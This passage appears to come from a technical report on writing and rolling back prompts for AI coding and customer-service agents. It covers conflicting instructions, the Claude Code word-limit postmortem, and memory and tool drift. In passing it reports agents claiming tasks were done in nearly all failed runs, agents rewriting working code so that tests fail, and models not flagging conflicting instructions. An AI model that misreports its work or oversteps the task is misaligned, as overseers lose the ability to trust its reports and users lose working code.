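- an instruction that depends on another without mentioning it; and
- passages repeated word for word.

Programs can check for repeated passages and priority markers, but an LLM has to check the rules that depend on meaning. Mason divided Claude Code's February 2026 prompt into 56 blocks. Checking every pair of blocks against every rule would have taken about 15,680 comparisons. Filtering out pairs that shared no topic, or that had the wrong kinds of instruction for a given rule, reduced this to between 100 and 200.

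Mason identified 21 problems in this prompt. Thirteen were overlaps, such as the instruction to read a file before editing it, which appeared in three places with slightly different wording. The overlapping instructions were consistent at the time, but a later edit to one copy could make them conflict. Two problems were unclear priorities and two were hidden dependencies. The remaining four were direct contradictions about TodoWrite, the agent's tool for keeping a task list. The general instructions were to "ALWAYS use" it, but the instructions for saving code changes and proposing them for review were to "NEVER use TodoWrite".

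Mason argues that an agent saving code must violate one of these instructions. This is true if the instructions are taken literally, but a reader could treat the specific prohibition as an exception to the general rule, as people often do with written rules. The text alone does not show which reading a model will act on, or whether it will act on the same one every time.

Some instructions conflict only in certain runs. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had instructions to explain each tool call in one sentence and to keep its output under three lines. An agent can follow both when a task needs one tool call, but Mason notes that it cannot when a task needs several.

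In October 2026 Mason corrected the original paper's account of Arbiter's other method, in which a series of LLMs read a prompt and reported anything interesting. The method had produced 152 findings across the prompts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The paper said that a human had reviewed all of them, but Mason had recorded no verdicts on individual findings. It also said that different models had confirmed one another's findings, which was impossible because the instructions told each model not to repeat earlier ones. Mason also withdrew the claim that different models find different kinds of problem, now calling it a hypothesis, and admitted applying the full stopping rule only to Claude Code.

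The 21 problems in Claude Code's prompt came from the other method, so these corrections do not affect them. But Mason labelled them by hand, with no second person checking, and judged the tool against those same labels. It is therefore unknown how many real conflicts Arbiter would miss in a new prompt, or how many false ones it would report.

An LLM that checks for conflicting instructions can raise many false alarms. When dos Santos and colleagues used one to check the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files of 100 popular projects, it flagged 28 files, and one of the researchers confirmed conflicts in 16 of them (57%). One of the 16, from a project called inkline, gave both "packages/ui/components" and "packages/components" as the location for new components. Conflicts were more common in long files, as about 81% of the files with a conflict had at least 200 lines, compared with 42% of the whole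 sample. Nobody checked the files that the LLM did not flag, so the true number of conflicts may be higher than 16.

A contradiction between instructions does not necessarily reduce compliance. In some of McMillan's sessions, an AGENTS.md file loaded alongside CLAUDE.md banned all comments inside functions except documentation, directly contradicting the "// @tracked" rule. Compliance with the "// @tracked" rule did not detectably fall, and the experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected a 10-point drop. However, this was only one pair of instructions, and that rule came with a reason (a code audit) that may have given it more weight. Anthropic warns, in documentation quoted by dos Santos and colleagues, that Claude "may pick one arbitrarily" if two rules contradict each other.

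When a contradiction does matter, the agent may not report it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two conflicting personas of equal authority. The models raised the conflict in 96% of answers when asked directly whether the personas were compatible. When they had an ordinary task to do, they stated that the personas were incompatible in only 7% of answers and mentioned no tension in 50%. A developer looking for conflicts is therefore better off asking the agent about them separately than waiting for it to bring them up.

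### Does it matter where an instruction is placed?

The same instruction could go in the system prompt, a project file, a tool description or the user's message. Huang and colleagues tested whether its position affects which instruction an agent follows when two conflict. They put two incompatible style rules in different places, gave the agent a task and recorded which rule it followed. In other runs they swapped the rules to separate the effect of position from the effect of content. The test covered nine models and four pairs of rules, and in 889 runs the agent clearly followed one rule over the other.

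System prompts, project files and user requests tied for the highest precedence, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. If models simply favoured the latest text in the prompt, the user's request would have ranked above the other two. The ranking is an average, and only six of the nine models showed exactly the same order. Still, it suggests that moving a rule from the system prompt to a skill description may weaken it, even if the wording stays the same.

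In the main part of Harness-IF, the benchmark this test comes from, models followed 83.1% of the rules in tool descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts. This difference can't show whether placement matters when there is no conflict, because the two places held different rules, and those in the system prompts may have been harder.

Eliav's experiment put identical lists of rules either in the system prompt or in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. A developer who moves instructions to suit one model may therefore get lower compliance after switching to another.

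### Choosing what to write down

If models meet many requirements by default but miss some when a prompt lists too many, it may be better to state only those they would otherwise miss. Yang and colleagues tested two automatic methods for improving prompts that listed 19 requirements, using Llama-3.3-70B. Both methods scored each candidate prompt with the validators for all 20 requirements, including any the prompt didn't mention.

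One method had an LLM repeatedly rewrite the whole prompt, which raised the average share of requirements met by 5.8 points. The rewrites put the requirements in a more logical order, merged related ones and sometimes dropped some. The other method searched for the best combination of requirements to include in the prompt. This raised the average by 3.8 points and made the prompts more than 40% shorter. Two existing optimisers that lacked the validators helped on some tasks but not on travel advice.

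The validators may not account for all of the improvement, because running them meant that each attempt required more computation. When the researchers gave one of the existing optimisers the same budget on the code-explanation task, it tried 60 prompts instead of 9 and came within 0.2 points of the rewriting method.

They also tried both methods on a coding agent that built websites from a public prompt with 25 requirements. With the original prompt, the agent met 44.1% of them. Rewriting raised this to 53.5%, and selecting requirements raised it to 47.4% with a prompt of 121 tokens instead of 431. With either method, the agent still missed about half of the requirements.

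Stronger models may gain less from having their instructions rewritten. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganise long lists of instructions and add a note on which should take priority when two conflicted. This raised compliance by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no reliable difference for Sonnet itself.

Leaving out a true detail can improve the result. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examined 47 programming problems on which models consistently did better after the researchers made the description less precise. In some of them, a stated limit on the input led the model to write an optimised program with a bug. When the description omitted the limit, the model wrote a simpler program that worked.

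However, a short prompt chosen for today's model may work less well when the model changes. Each line that a developer removes because the model already complies becomes an unstated requirement, and in Yang and colleagues' tests, unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to suffer a large drop in compliance after an update. The researchers therefore recommend keeping a full list of requirements outside the prompt, testing all of them whenever the prompt or the model changes, and choosing again which ones to state. The team then needs to version the list as well as the prompt, because the prompt no longer contains every requirement.

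## How did a word limit that passed weeks of testing make Claude Code worse?

On 23 April 2026, after weeks of complaints that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traces the complaints to three changes, one of which was a two-sentence addition to the system prompt.

### The instruction and its testing

Anthropic wrote the addition for Opus 4.7, a new model that produced longer text than its predecessor. According to the postmortem, the extra length made the model "smarter on hard problems" but also used more output tokens. The addition instructed the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". This exception applied only to final responses.

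Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no regression in its evaluations. It released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, its engineers tested the effect of removing individual lines from the system prompt, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, in version 2.1.116.

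The instruction addressed a habit of Opus 4.7, but Claude Code also sent it to the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic lists all three models as affected but gives no figure for Sonnet.

### Why the cause was hard to find

The other two changes were not in the text of the prompt, so comparing prompt versions would not have revealed them. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had found that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Users soon complained, and Anthropic added notices about how to change the setting, but most people kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

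The third change introduced a bug in the harness. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said on Hacker News that Anthropic did this because resuming a very long session meant processing up to 900,000 tokens again, which used up much of a customer's allowance. But the bug made Claude Code clear the reasoning at every later turn too, and the model became forgetful and repetitive.

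Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

How much a person noticed the bug depended on how often they returned to idle sessions. Someone who always started a new session instead would never have encountered it. Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case", but the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

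The release dates show which of the three changes could have caused a complaint at a given time:

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium default effort | Users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 who kept the default |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium default effort and lost reasoning | The same users, and anyone on these models who resumed an idle session |
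| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning | Users of these models who resumed an idle session |
| 10–15 April | None of the three | Users who had not yet installed the fix |
| 16–20 April | Word limit | Users of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The word limit therefore cannot explain complaints made before 16 April, which make up most of the controversy. Fortune (2026) reported on the backlash on 14 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. InfoQ considers that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but Cherny replied to the analysis in early April, before the word limit existed.

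In that reply, posted under the name bcherny, Cherny rejected one suspected cause, a February setting that hid the model's reasoning from the screen, saying that it did not affect the reasoning itself. Anthropic's early public explanations focused on effort. When Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company pointed to Cherny's 6 March post about changing the effort setting. The article appeared on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic had restored the higher default. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 April that the postmortem went further than the company's first explanations, which had covered only changes listed in its public changelog.

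Even after 16 April, users would have struggled to identify the word limit. Anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 on its release day got a new model and a new instruction together, so they could not tell which had caused a bad result. People who stayed on an older model avoided that problem, but their results could still vary by chance. In the Hacker News discussion of *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one commenter described asking Claude several times for a plan for the same small app, without changing any model settings. The first plan was excellent, the next ones were much worse, and a later one was about as good as the first.

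Anthropic had the same difficulty on a larger scale. It began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

### What the 3% drop establishes

The ablations are much better evidence against the word limit than the complaints are, because they compared prompts that differed by a known line. But Anthropic does not say whether 3% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. If the agent solved 60% of the tasks without the instruction, a relative drop of 3% would lower that to 58.2%, and a drop of 3 percentage points would lower it to 57%.

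The postmortem also omits the evaluation's name, its tasks and the number of times the engineers ran it. A drop this small can take many runs to distinguish from chance, and the more evaluations a team runs, the more likely it is that at least one score falls by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models' scores fell on the same evaluation, but nobody outside the company can calculate how much less likely without the number of runs.

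Anthropic reported a 3 percent drop on one evaluation in a broader set and gave no results for the others, so the figure could understate the harm to some kinds of work and overstate it for others. Press reports made the finding sound broader than it was. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reported a "3 percent quality drop", and InfoQ used nearly the same words.

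The first tests may have missed the drop because they did not include this evaluation. Anthropic's contrast between its original and "broader" sets suggests this, but Anthropic does not say so directly in the postmortem. Alternatively, the rest of the prompt may have changed in the meantime. Anthropic states that the instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but does not list those changes.

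Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks with the old prompt, and still solves 60% if a developer adds either the word limit or some other new line, but solves only 57% with both. Testing each addition separately would reveal no problem, but removing the word limit from the finished prompt would raise the score by 3 points. Anthropic has not published results for all four combinations, so it is unclear whether its changes interacted this way or each did some harm of its own. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that the word limit had an "outsized effect", which suggests that it caused most of the decline.

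### Why might shorter text lead to worse code?

The postmortem does not explain this. One plausible reason is that text written between tool calls stays in the model's input, so a remark about why a test failed, or which other file has the same fault, can help many steps later. With only 25 words, the model may leave the remark out.

Anthropic said that verbosity helped Opus 4.7 with hard problems, which is consistent with this explanation. The bug also gives it some indirect support, since the model performed worse once it lost its earlier reasoning. But the word limit didn't cover that reasoning, so a model that does most of its planning in its reasoning might lose little by writing shorter remarks.

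The instruction to be brief may also have led the model to do less work, for example by reading fewer files or skipping a check. Alternatively, most of the damage may have come from the 100-word limit on final responses, if the evaluation scored the agent's explanations as well as its code.

Testing the two limits separately would help decide between these explanations. Anthropic could also compare trajectories with and without the instruction to see whether the agent read fewer files or ran fewer tests. It has published neither comparison.

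### Did similar instructions remain after the revert?

InfoQ reports that a Reddit user "independently confirmed" that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after 20 April. The user blamed phrases such as "short and concise" and "don't narrate deliberation" for making the model skip rereading and checking. To counter these instructions, the user wrote a hook that ran before each call to the tools for writing files, editing files and starting other agents.

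InfoQ is wrong to treat the improvement it reports from the hook as confirmation that the word limit had reduced quality. Anthropic had already withdrawn the word limit when the hook was used, and the hook targeted five different failings. InfoQ also gives no measurements from before and after the hook.

Better evidence supports the narrower claim that other instructions to be brief remained in place. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* is an archive of prompt text that the makers of a developer tool extract from each release of the program. Its list for version 2.1.114, released on 17 April while the word limit was in force, includes a 297-token passage asking for brief updates and concise summaries, and a 16-token instruction to give short responses. Its list for version 2.1.186, released on 22 June, includes both passages with the same descriptions and lengths.

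However, Claude Code includes much of its prompt text only under certain conditions, so a passage in the program may not reach every user. The archive was also incomplete in April. Its list for version 2.1.114 has no separate entry for the word limit, and in June its makers expanded its coverage from 350 prompts to 515.

The prompt also contained similar instructions before Anthropic added the word limit on 16 April. On 2 April, in *Claude Code Prompt Patcher*, a developer posting as roman01la (2026) counted 15 to 20 places in the prompt with instructions to do minimal work, and three or four with instructions to be thorough. The Reddit user's claim is therefore compatible with Anthropic's account, because Anthropic could withdraw the word limit and still leave the older instructions in place.

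Anthropic does not appear to have answered the claim directly. Its fullest later account of the prompt, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), published on 24 July, does not mention the word limit. It does acknowledge that the company had been "overconstraining" Claude Code and that single requests sometimes contained conflicting instructions, for example about whether to document code. By then, Anthropic had removed over 80% of the system prompt for its newer models. On 20 August, the independent newsletter The Daily Claude (2026) reported that Claude Code had gained a built-in "Concise" output style, which made brevity a setting.

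### What did Anthropic change afterwards?

Anthropic announced new controls in its postmortem, but some users doubted they would be enough. One Hacker News commenter asked why the bad instruction had not been caught by the extra quality evaluations that Anthropic had promised after an earlier set of faults, in September 2025. Another pointed out that better code review would not have prevented two of the three problems, since the lower effort and the word limit were deliberate decisions. Code review might have helped with the third problem, a bug. When Anthropic reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change with the relevant repositories available, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

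The best later evidence is *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an edited transcript of a public interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar in early July. The table compares what they said, and what Anthropic wrote that month, with the promises made in April.

| Announced in April | Evidence from July |
|---|---|
| Run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt | The team used external and internal evaluations, but did not say whether every change went through all of them |
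| Continue ablations to measure the effect of each line | The team had reviewed every instruction in the prompt, but did not describe regular ablations |
| Make prompt changes easier to review and audit | A designated owner had to approve every change to the system prompt |
| Apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are meant for | Different models had different system prompts |
| Have more staff use the exact public version | Staff still received new features before the public, and the team gave no figure for the public version |
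| Improve the automated code reviewer | The reviewer ran on all of Anthropic's repositories, and its test set included changes that had caused incidents |
| Use soak periods (trial use before full release) and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence | No mention |
| Explain product decisions on X and GitHub | No mention, and Claude Code's prompts were still unpublished |

Separate prompts address the clearest mistake in the April release, sending all three models an instruction written for one. The evidence for the other testing promises is less specific, and most of it comes from Anthropic's own staff. Outsiders cannot easily check it while the prompts are unpublished. Willison told the interviewees that people still had to intercept the program's requests to read the prompts, and Wu agreed to pass on a request to publish them.

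Wu said "We don't have complete confidence" when asked whether the team could be sure that a change to the system prompt improved the product. The team's evaluations had mainly measured whether Claude fixed bugs and passed tests when it had a full description of the task. They could miss behaviour that users disliked, such as stopping after two of a task's five parts to ask whether to continue. The team was therefore writing new evaluations based on complaints, starting with the most important.

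In July, Anthropic reported "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations" after cutting over 80% of the prompt for its newer models. Weeks of testing had also shown no regression from the word limit in April. The July result is more reassuring if the evaluations were broader than before, but Anthropic did not say which ones it used or how small a loss they could detect.

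## Why may restoring the old text not restore the old behaviour?

Anthropic withdrew the word limit by deleting two sentences from a prompt. A deletion like this restores the earlier behaviour only if the model, tools, harness, memory and environment are the same as before.

### When a rollback works

Suppose the refund agent starts every case in a new conversation and keeps no notes. Its team requests a fixed model snapshot and has not changed the harness, the order lookup or the payment tool. If the team deletes "without delay", the agent's first prompt for any case is the same as it was before the edit. The model and tools also respond as they did then, so the agent returns to its old distribution over trajectories, although individual answers still vary.

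Providers offer models that are almost completely fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one set of weights (the numbers a model learned in training), and any updated model gets a new ID. The systems around the model can still change, including the safety classifiers and the software that samples tokens. Anthropic acknowledges that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour under the same ID.

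### The model behind the name

A model name saved with an old prompt may refer to a different model by the time a team restores the prompt. Before the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic offered short names such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which pointed to the newest dated snapshot of that version. According to Anthropic's *Models overview* from 2025, the company typically moved these names within a week of releasing a new snapshot. Since the 4.6 generation, a name without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, is itself a fixed snapshot, so a missing date no longer shows that a name can move. OpenAI also has movable names, such as gpt-5.6, which points to gpt-5.6-sol. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* advises developers who use the short name to record the model name returned with the response.

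Providers eventually retire fixed model snapshots. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a retirement date of 30 November 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, when its snapshot will be 14 months old, and requests to retired models fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models. OpenAI normally promises six months' notice for its main models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for preview models. It will shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity, but most teams with a prompt from the GPT-5 period will have to restore it on a newer model.

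The settings saved with a prompt can stop working as well. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling settings from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, so a saved request that sets a temperature now returns an error in that version. Settings that the old request left out are more dangerous, because the new model applies its own defaults without returning an error, so the team may not notice the change. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.4 commonly did no reasoning unless a request specified it, whereas GPT-5.6 reasons at medium effort by default. Likewise, according to Anthropic's migration guide, a request that leaves out the thinking setting runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Opus 5.

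The service that stores a team's old versions can also shut down. OpenAI stored reusable prompts for developers on its servers, but in June 2026 it announced that this service would shut down on 30 November and told developers to move the text into their application code.

### Old text on a new model

If the old model snapshot is gone, the restored text runs on a model it wasn't written for. Developers often write instructions to correct a particular model's weaknesses, and the same instructions can cause new problems on a model that doesn't have those weaknesses. Anthropic tells developers moving to Opus 5 to remove instructions to double-check work, because the model already does so and the instructions make it check too much. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that skills written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" for Fable 5 and can make its output worse.

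OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* also cautions that old prompts tend to specify the process in too much detail, which can make answers mechanical. Willison (2026) highlighted OpenAI's advice to treat GPT-5.5 as a new family of models and begin with the smallest prompt that works. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions but also more sensitive to those in AGENTS.md and skill files. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file may make it stop work early. If the old text is restored, a contradiction that caused no trouble on an older model could therefore make the newer one stop early.

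The companies don't publish measurements with this advice, so it doesn't show how often an old prompt does worse on a new model. It is plausible that some do, since Yang and colleagues found that model updates changed how often models met requirements even when the prompt stayed the same.

In OpenAI's migration procedure, developers first run the old model with the old prompt and settings. Before editing the prompt, they run the new model with the same prompt and, as far as possible, the same reasoning effort. This second run shows how the agent would behave if the team later restored the old prompt but kept the new model. A team that upgrades the model and rewrites the prompt in one step doesn't have this result when it considers a rollback.

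### Tools and harness

An old prompt may name a tool that no longer exists. The call then fails visibly, and the agent may find another way to do the task. A tool that keeps its name but works differently is harder to notice. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Todoist, a to-do list application that ranks tasks from 1 to 4. In some of its programming interfaces 1 is the highest priority, and in others 4 is. If a team switches from the first kind to the second and later restores a prompt with the line "give urgent tasks priority 1", the agent will give urgent tasks the lowest priority and receive no error.

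Harness code written for one model may also fail on the next. Developers could force Claude Fable 5 to call a particular tool, but Fable 5.1 rejects such requests, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Suppose the refund agent's harness used this option to force an order lookup at the start of each case, and the developers removed that code when they upgraded. Restoring the old prompt brings back the sentence about looking up the order but not the code that enforced it, so the model can now skip the lookup.

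### What the agent learned in the meantime

Restoring the old text does not change the conversations the agent held while the withdrawn text was in use, or any notes it may have written then. In a conversation that is still open, the model receives the old system prompt again, followed by the replies and tool calls it produced under the withdrawn one.

Xu and colleagues studied how an agent's own history affects its use of tools that have changed. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. One version of the calendar, for example, called the participants of an event "attendees" and the other called them "guests". Some agents completed a task on one version and then received a similar task on either the same version or the other. Other agents did only the second task. A call in the wrong form produced no error. The calendar ignored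 the unknown field, saved the event without participants and reported that it had accepted the request.

The researchers tested six models in 12,624 runs. Some tests used incomplete documentation, which gave the range of a value but not its meaning. In these tests, agents with experience of the current version succeeded in every task, agents with no experience in 63%, and agents with experience of the other version in only 23%. Complete documentation raised inexperienced agents' success rate to 88–100%, depending on the kind of change, but agents with out-of-date experience still succeeded in only 26–49% of tasks.

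The experienced agents had mostly stopped checking the documentation, and searched it before first changing the stored data in at most 6% of their runs. Even when the tool's definition listed "guests", many agents wrote "attendees", as they had before. With complete documentation, the agents reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs, so a team relying on these reports would have missed nearly all of the failures.

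These results also apply to rolling back a tool, because Xu and colleagues tested every change in both directions. An agent that has learned the new version has out-of-date experience once the team restores the old one. A team that restores the text and tools but leaves the agent's history unchanged can therefore create the mismatch it was trying to remove.

The problem also carried over into new conversations through saved notes. In further tests, the researchers had agents store their experience in a memory file, in searchable notes, or as a reusable script with a note. Success was 20 to 30 percentage points lower with out-of-date experience than with valid experience. The gap was 53 points when the experience was in the conversation itself. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files recorded the field or value from the earlier version.

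A warning may not be enough. The table shows how often agents succeeded after various additions when they had complete documentation but also out-of-date experience in the conversation. The last row comes from a separate run, in which agents succeeded 45% of the time without the addition.

| Addition | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Version number in every tool description, and a notice of the update | 50% |
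| Instruction in the system prompt to check the documentation | 29% |
| The same instruction next to the user's request | 99% |
| Instruction to read back the saved result and correct it | 91% |
| Tool returns the saved result after every change | 79% |

Labelling a memory file with the version of the service did little either, reducing the loss from 27 points to 20. A label shows which version a note came from, but the agent still has to compare it with the current version and look up what changed. Agents rarely did the lookup unless an instruction to do so was placed next to the request. Even then, success rose only from 23% to 25% when the documentation lacked the answer. Reading back the result worked whether or not the documentation had the answer, with 69% success when it did not. This took 6.5 to 10.6 model calls per task, compared with about 3 for an agent with valid experience.

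Agents followed the system prompt's instruction to check the documentation in 98% of the earlier tasks but in only 4% of the final ones. This shows that an agent's recent habits can outweigh a standing instruction, which is worrying for rollbacks because restored text usually goes in the system prompt. However, the instruction was present from the start, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer changes the system prompt halfway through a conversation.

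Agents copied good habits too. When the researchers wrote the earlier task by hand and included a step that read back the result, agents read back the result in 84% of final tasks, compared with 17% when the earlier task lacked that step. By the same mechanism, a refund agent that has approved several refunds without a lookup in one conversation might continue to do so after its team removes "without delay" from the instructions. The safest course is to start new conversations after a rollback, although this discards whatever the customer has already explained.

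Moving an open conversation back to an older model also loses the newer model's reasoning. Fable 5.1 can read earlier Claude models' reasoning in a conversation, but Anthropic states that Fable 5, Opus 5 and earlier models cannot read Fable 5.1's. The older model continues without the reasons for the latest steps, much as Claude Code did in March 2026 when a bug cleared its reasoning.

### Restoring memory as well as text

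If notes written under the withdrawn text keep the old behaviour from returning, a team can restore an earlier version of the notes too. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit. Each time the agent writes to its long-term memory, ChronoMem saves a snapshot of the whole memory and a short description of what changed. To roll back, it loads an earlier snapshot and limits all reading from then on to that version. It also deletes the versions saved after that snapshot, so the team can't undo the rollback.

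A user can select a snapshot by its ID or describe it in ordinary language, for example by asking to undo the update about a trip. ChronoMem then ranks the saved descriptions twice, once by shared words and once by similarity of meaning. It combines the two rankings with this formula, in which k is a constant, usually 60:

score(version) = 1 / (k + rank by words) + 1 / (k + rank by meaning)

A version ranked first in one list and third in the other scores about 0.032, while one ranked first and fortieth scores about 0.026. Another model then reorders the best candidates. The system's first choice was the right version for only 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations. On MemoryAgentBench, which feeds an agent information in stages, the figure is 33.4% in Su and colleagues' results table and 39.4% in their text. A team that knows the ID of the version it wants can skip the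 ranking.

The main experiment compared restoring a snapshot with asking the model to behave as if the later information did not exist. The agent received the whole history, then a request to go back, then questions about the earlier state. The table shows the range of scores across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LoCoMo is scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and MemoryAgentBench by accuracy.

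| Method | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Request to roll back, with the memory unchanged | 0.9–2.8% | 0.0–1.2% |
| Full history in the prompt, with an instruction to answer as if rolled back | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% |
| Search for relevant records in the unrestored memory | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |
| Restored snapshot | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |

The scores near zero probably make instructions look weaker than they are. The same models did much better when given the full history, which suggests that they often lacked the facts they needed in the first test. The full-history test is a fairer comparison, and there restoring the snapshot still scored higher, by about 17 to 18 points on LoCoMo and 30 to 33 on MemoryAgentBench. Current models are far stronger than these three and may be better at ignoring information on request. Still, ignoring information is harder than never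 receiving it, and the results are consistent with the failure of update notices in *Experience Rot*.

Restoring everything from a snapshot taken before the edit can remove useful information. The refund agent's notes from the past week may include a customer's new address as well as a bad habit, and the snapshot contains neither. Google's Vertex AI service can restore a single memory by its ID, according to Su and colleagues, but someone has to work out which notes the withdrawn text influenced. The Agent Development Kit's rewind function restores one session but does not change memory shared between sessions.

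### A restored file may be out of date

A team that restores last month's version of a project file such as AGENTS.md also restores last month's description of the code, which may no longer be true. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* cites a case in which the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, but for 13 days a skill file for agents still listed version 18.

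The same study tested whether agents follow the instruction file or the existing code when the two conflict. The researchers built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the code consistently used another, such as print() in the file and the logging library in the code. They asked Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol to add a feature to each project. Each feature required four or five choices between the two conventions. The agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%.

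Claude Code mentioned the conflict with the file in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

The researchers attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness delivers the file as an instruction, whereas the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. To test whether the same ranking could solve the problem, the researchers added one sentence to the user's instruction file. It told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when code and documentation disagree, and to report each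 inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. No agent rewrote existing code, and all 160 runs with the sentence passed their tests, compared with 89.4% of runs without it.

The result fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, because they never put the same file in a lower-ranked position. They also tested only projects in which the file was wrong. The sentence could do harm when the code is wrong, as it often is after a rollback. Suppose version 2 of a file told agents to use print(), and the agents converted half of a project to it before the team restored version 1, which asks for logging. Without the sentence, agents would probably follow the restored file. With it, they might copy the existing print() calls instead.

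### Actions that stay done

A rollback doesn't return money, unsend emails or recover deleted files. Su and colleagues exclude such effects from ChronoMem and leave them to each application. A later action can partly make up for some of them, such as a correction sent after a wrong email, but somebody has to find the affected cases first. Published text can also reach the agent again through a web search, as happened with xAI's chatbot Grok.

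Restoring memory can cause further errors. If the refund agent paid a customer on Tuesday and its team restores Monday's notes on Wednesday, the notes no longer mention the payment. If the customer writes again, the agent may pay a second time unless the order database shows the refund. The agent may also pay twice if the team stops it during a payment, because the money may have left before the harness recorded it, and the task would still look unfinished when the agent restarts.

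*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends giving every outside action its own identifier and recording the intended action before carrying it out. If the agent retries, it sends the same identifier. A payment service can then return the earlier result instead of paying twice, or the harness can pass the case to a process that checks what happened. This protects customers only if the record of payments is stored outside the memory that the team restores.

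### A refund agent over ten days

Suppose that the shop releases version 2 of its refund prompt, with the words "without delay", on day 3 and restores version 1 on day 10. Nobody plans any other change, but four happen anyway:

- On day 5 the provider moves the model name to a newer snapshot.
- On day 6 the payment company renames the refund tool's "notify" field, which triggers an email to the customer, to "notify_customer". Its service ignores the old name.
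- On day 7 the harness updates itself and starts shortening long conversations earlier.
- On day 8 the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, and nobody edits the prompt.

| Part | Day 1 | Day 9 | Day 10, after the rollback | Back as on day 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 1 | Yes |
| Model | Older snapshot | Newer snapshot | Newer snapshot | No |
| Tools | "notify" | "notify_customer" | "notify_customer" | No |
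| Harness | Shortens history late | Shortens history early | Shortens history early | No |
| Open conversations | Replies under version 1 | Many replies under version 2 | The same replies, now below version 1 | Only in new conversations |
| Memory | Notes from careful cases | Added notes on quick approvals and the "notify" field | Unchanged from day 9 | No |
| Environment | 30-day refund period | 14-day refund period | 14-day refund period | No |
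| Refunds paid | None under version 2 | A week of refunds under version 2 | Still paid | No |

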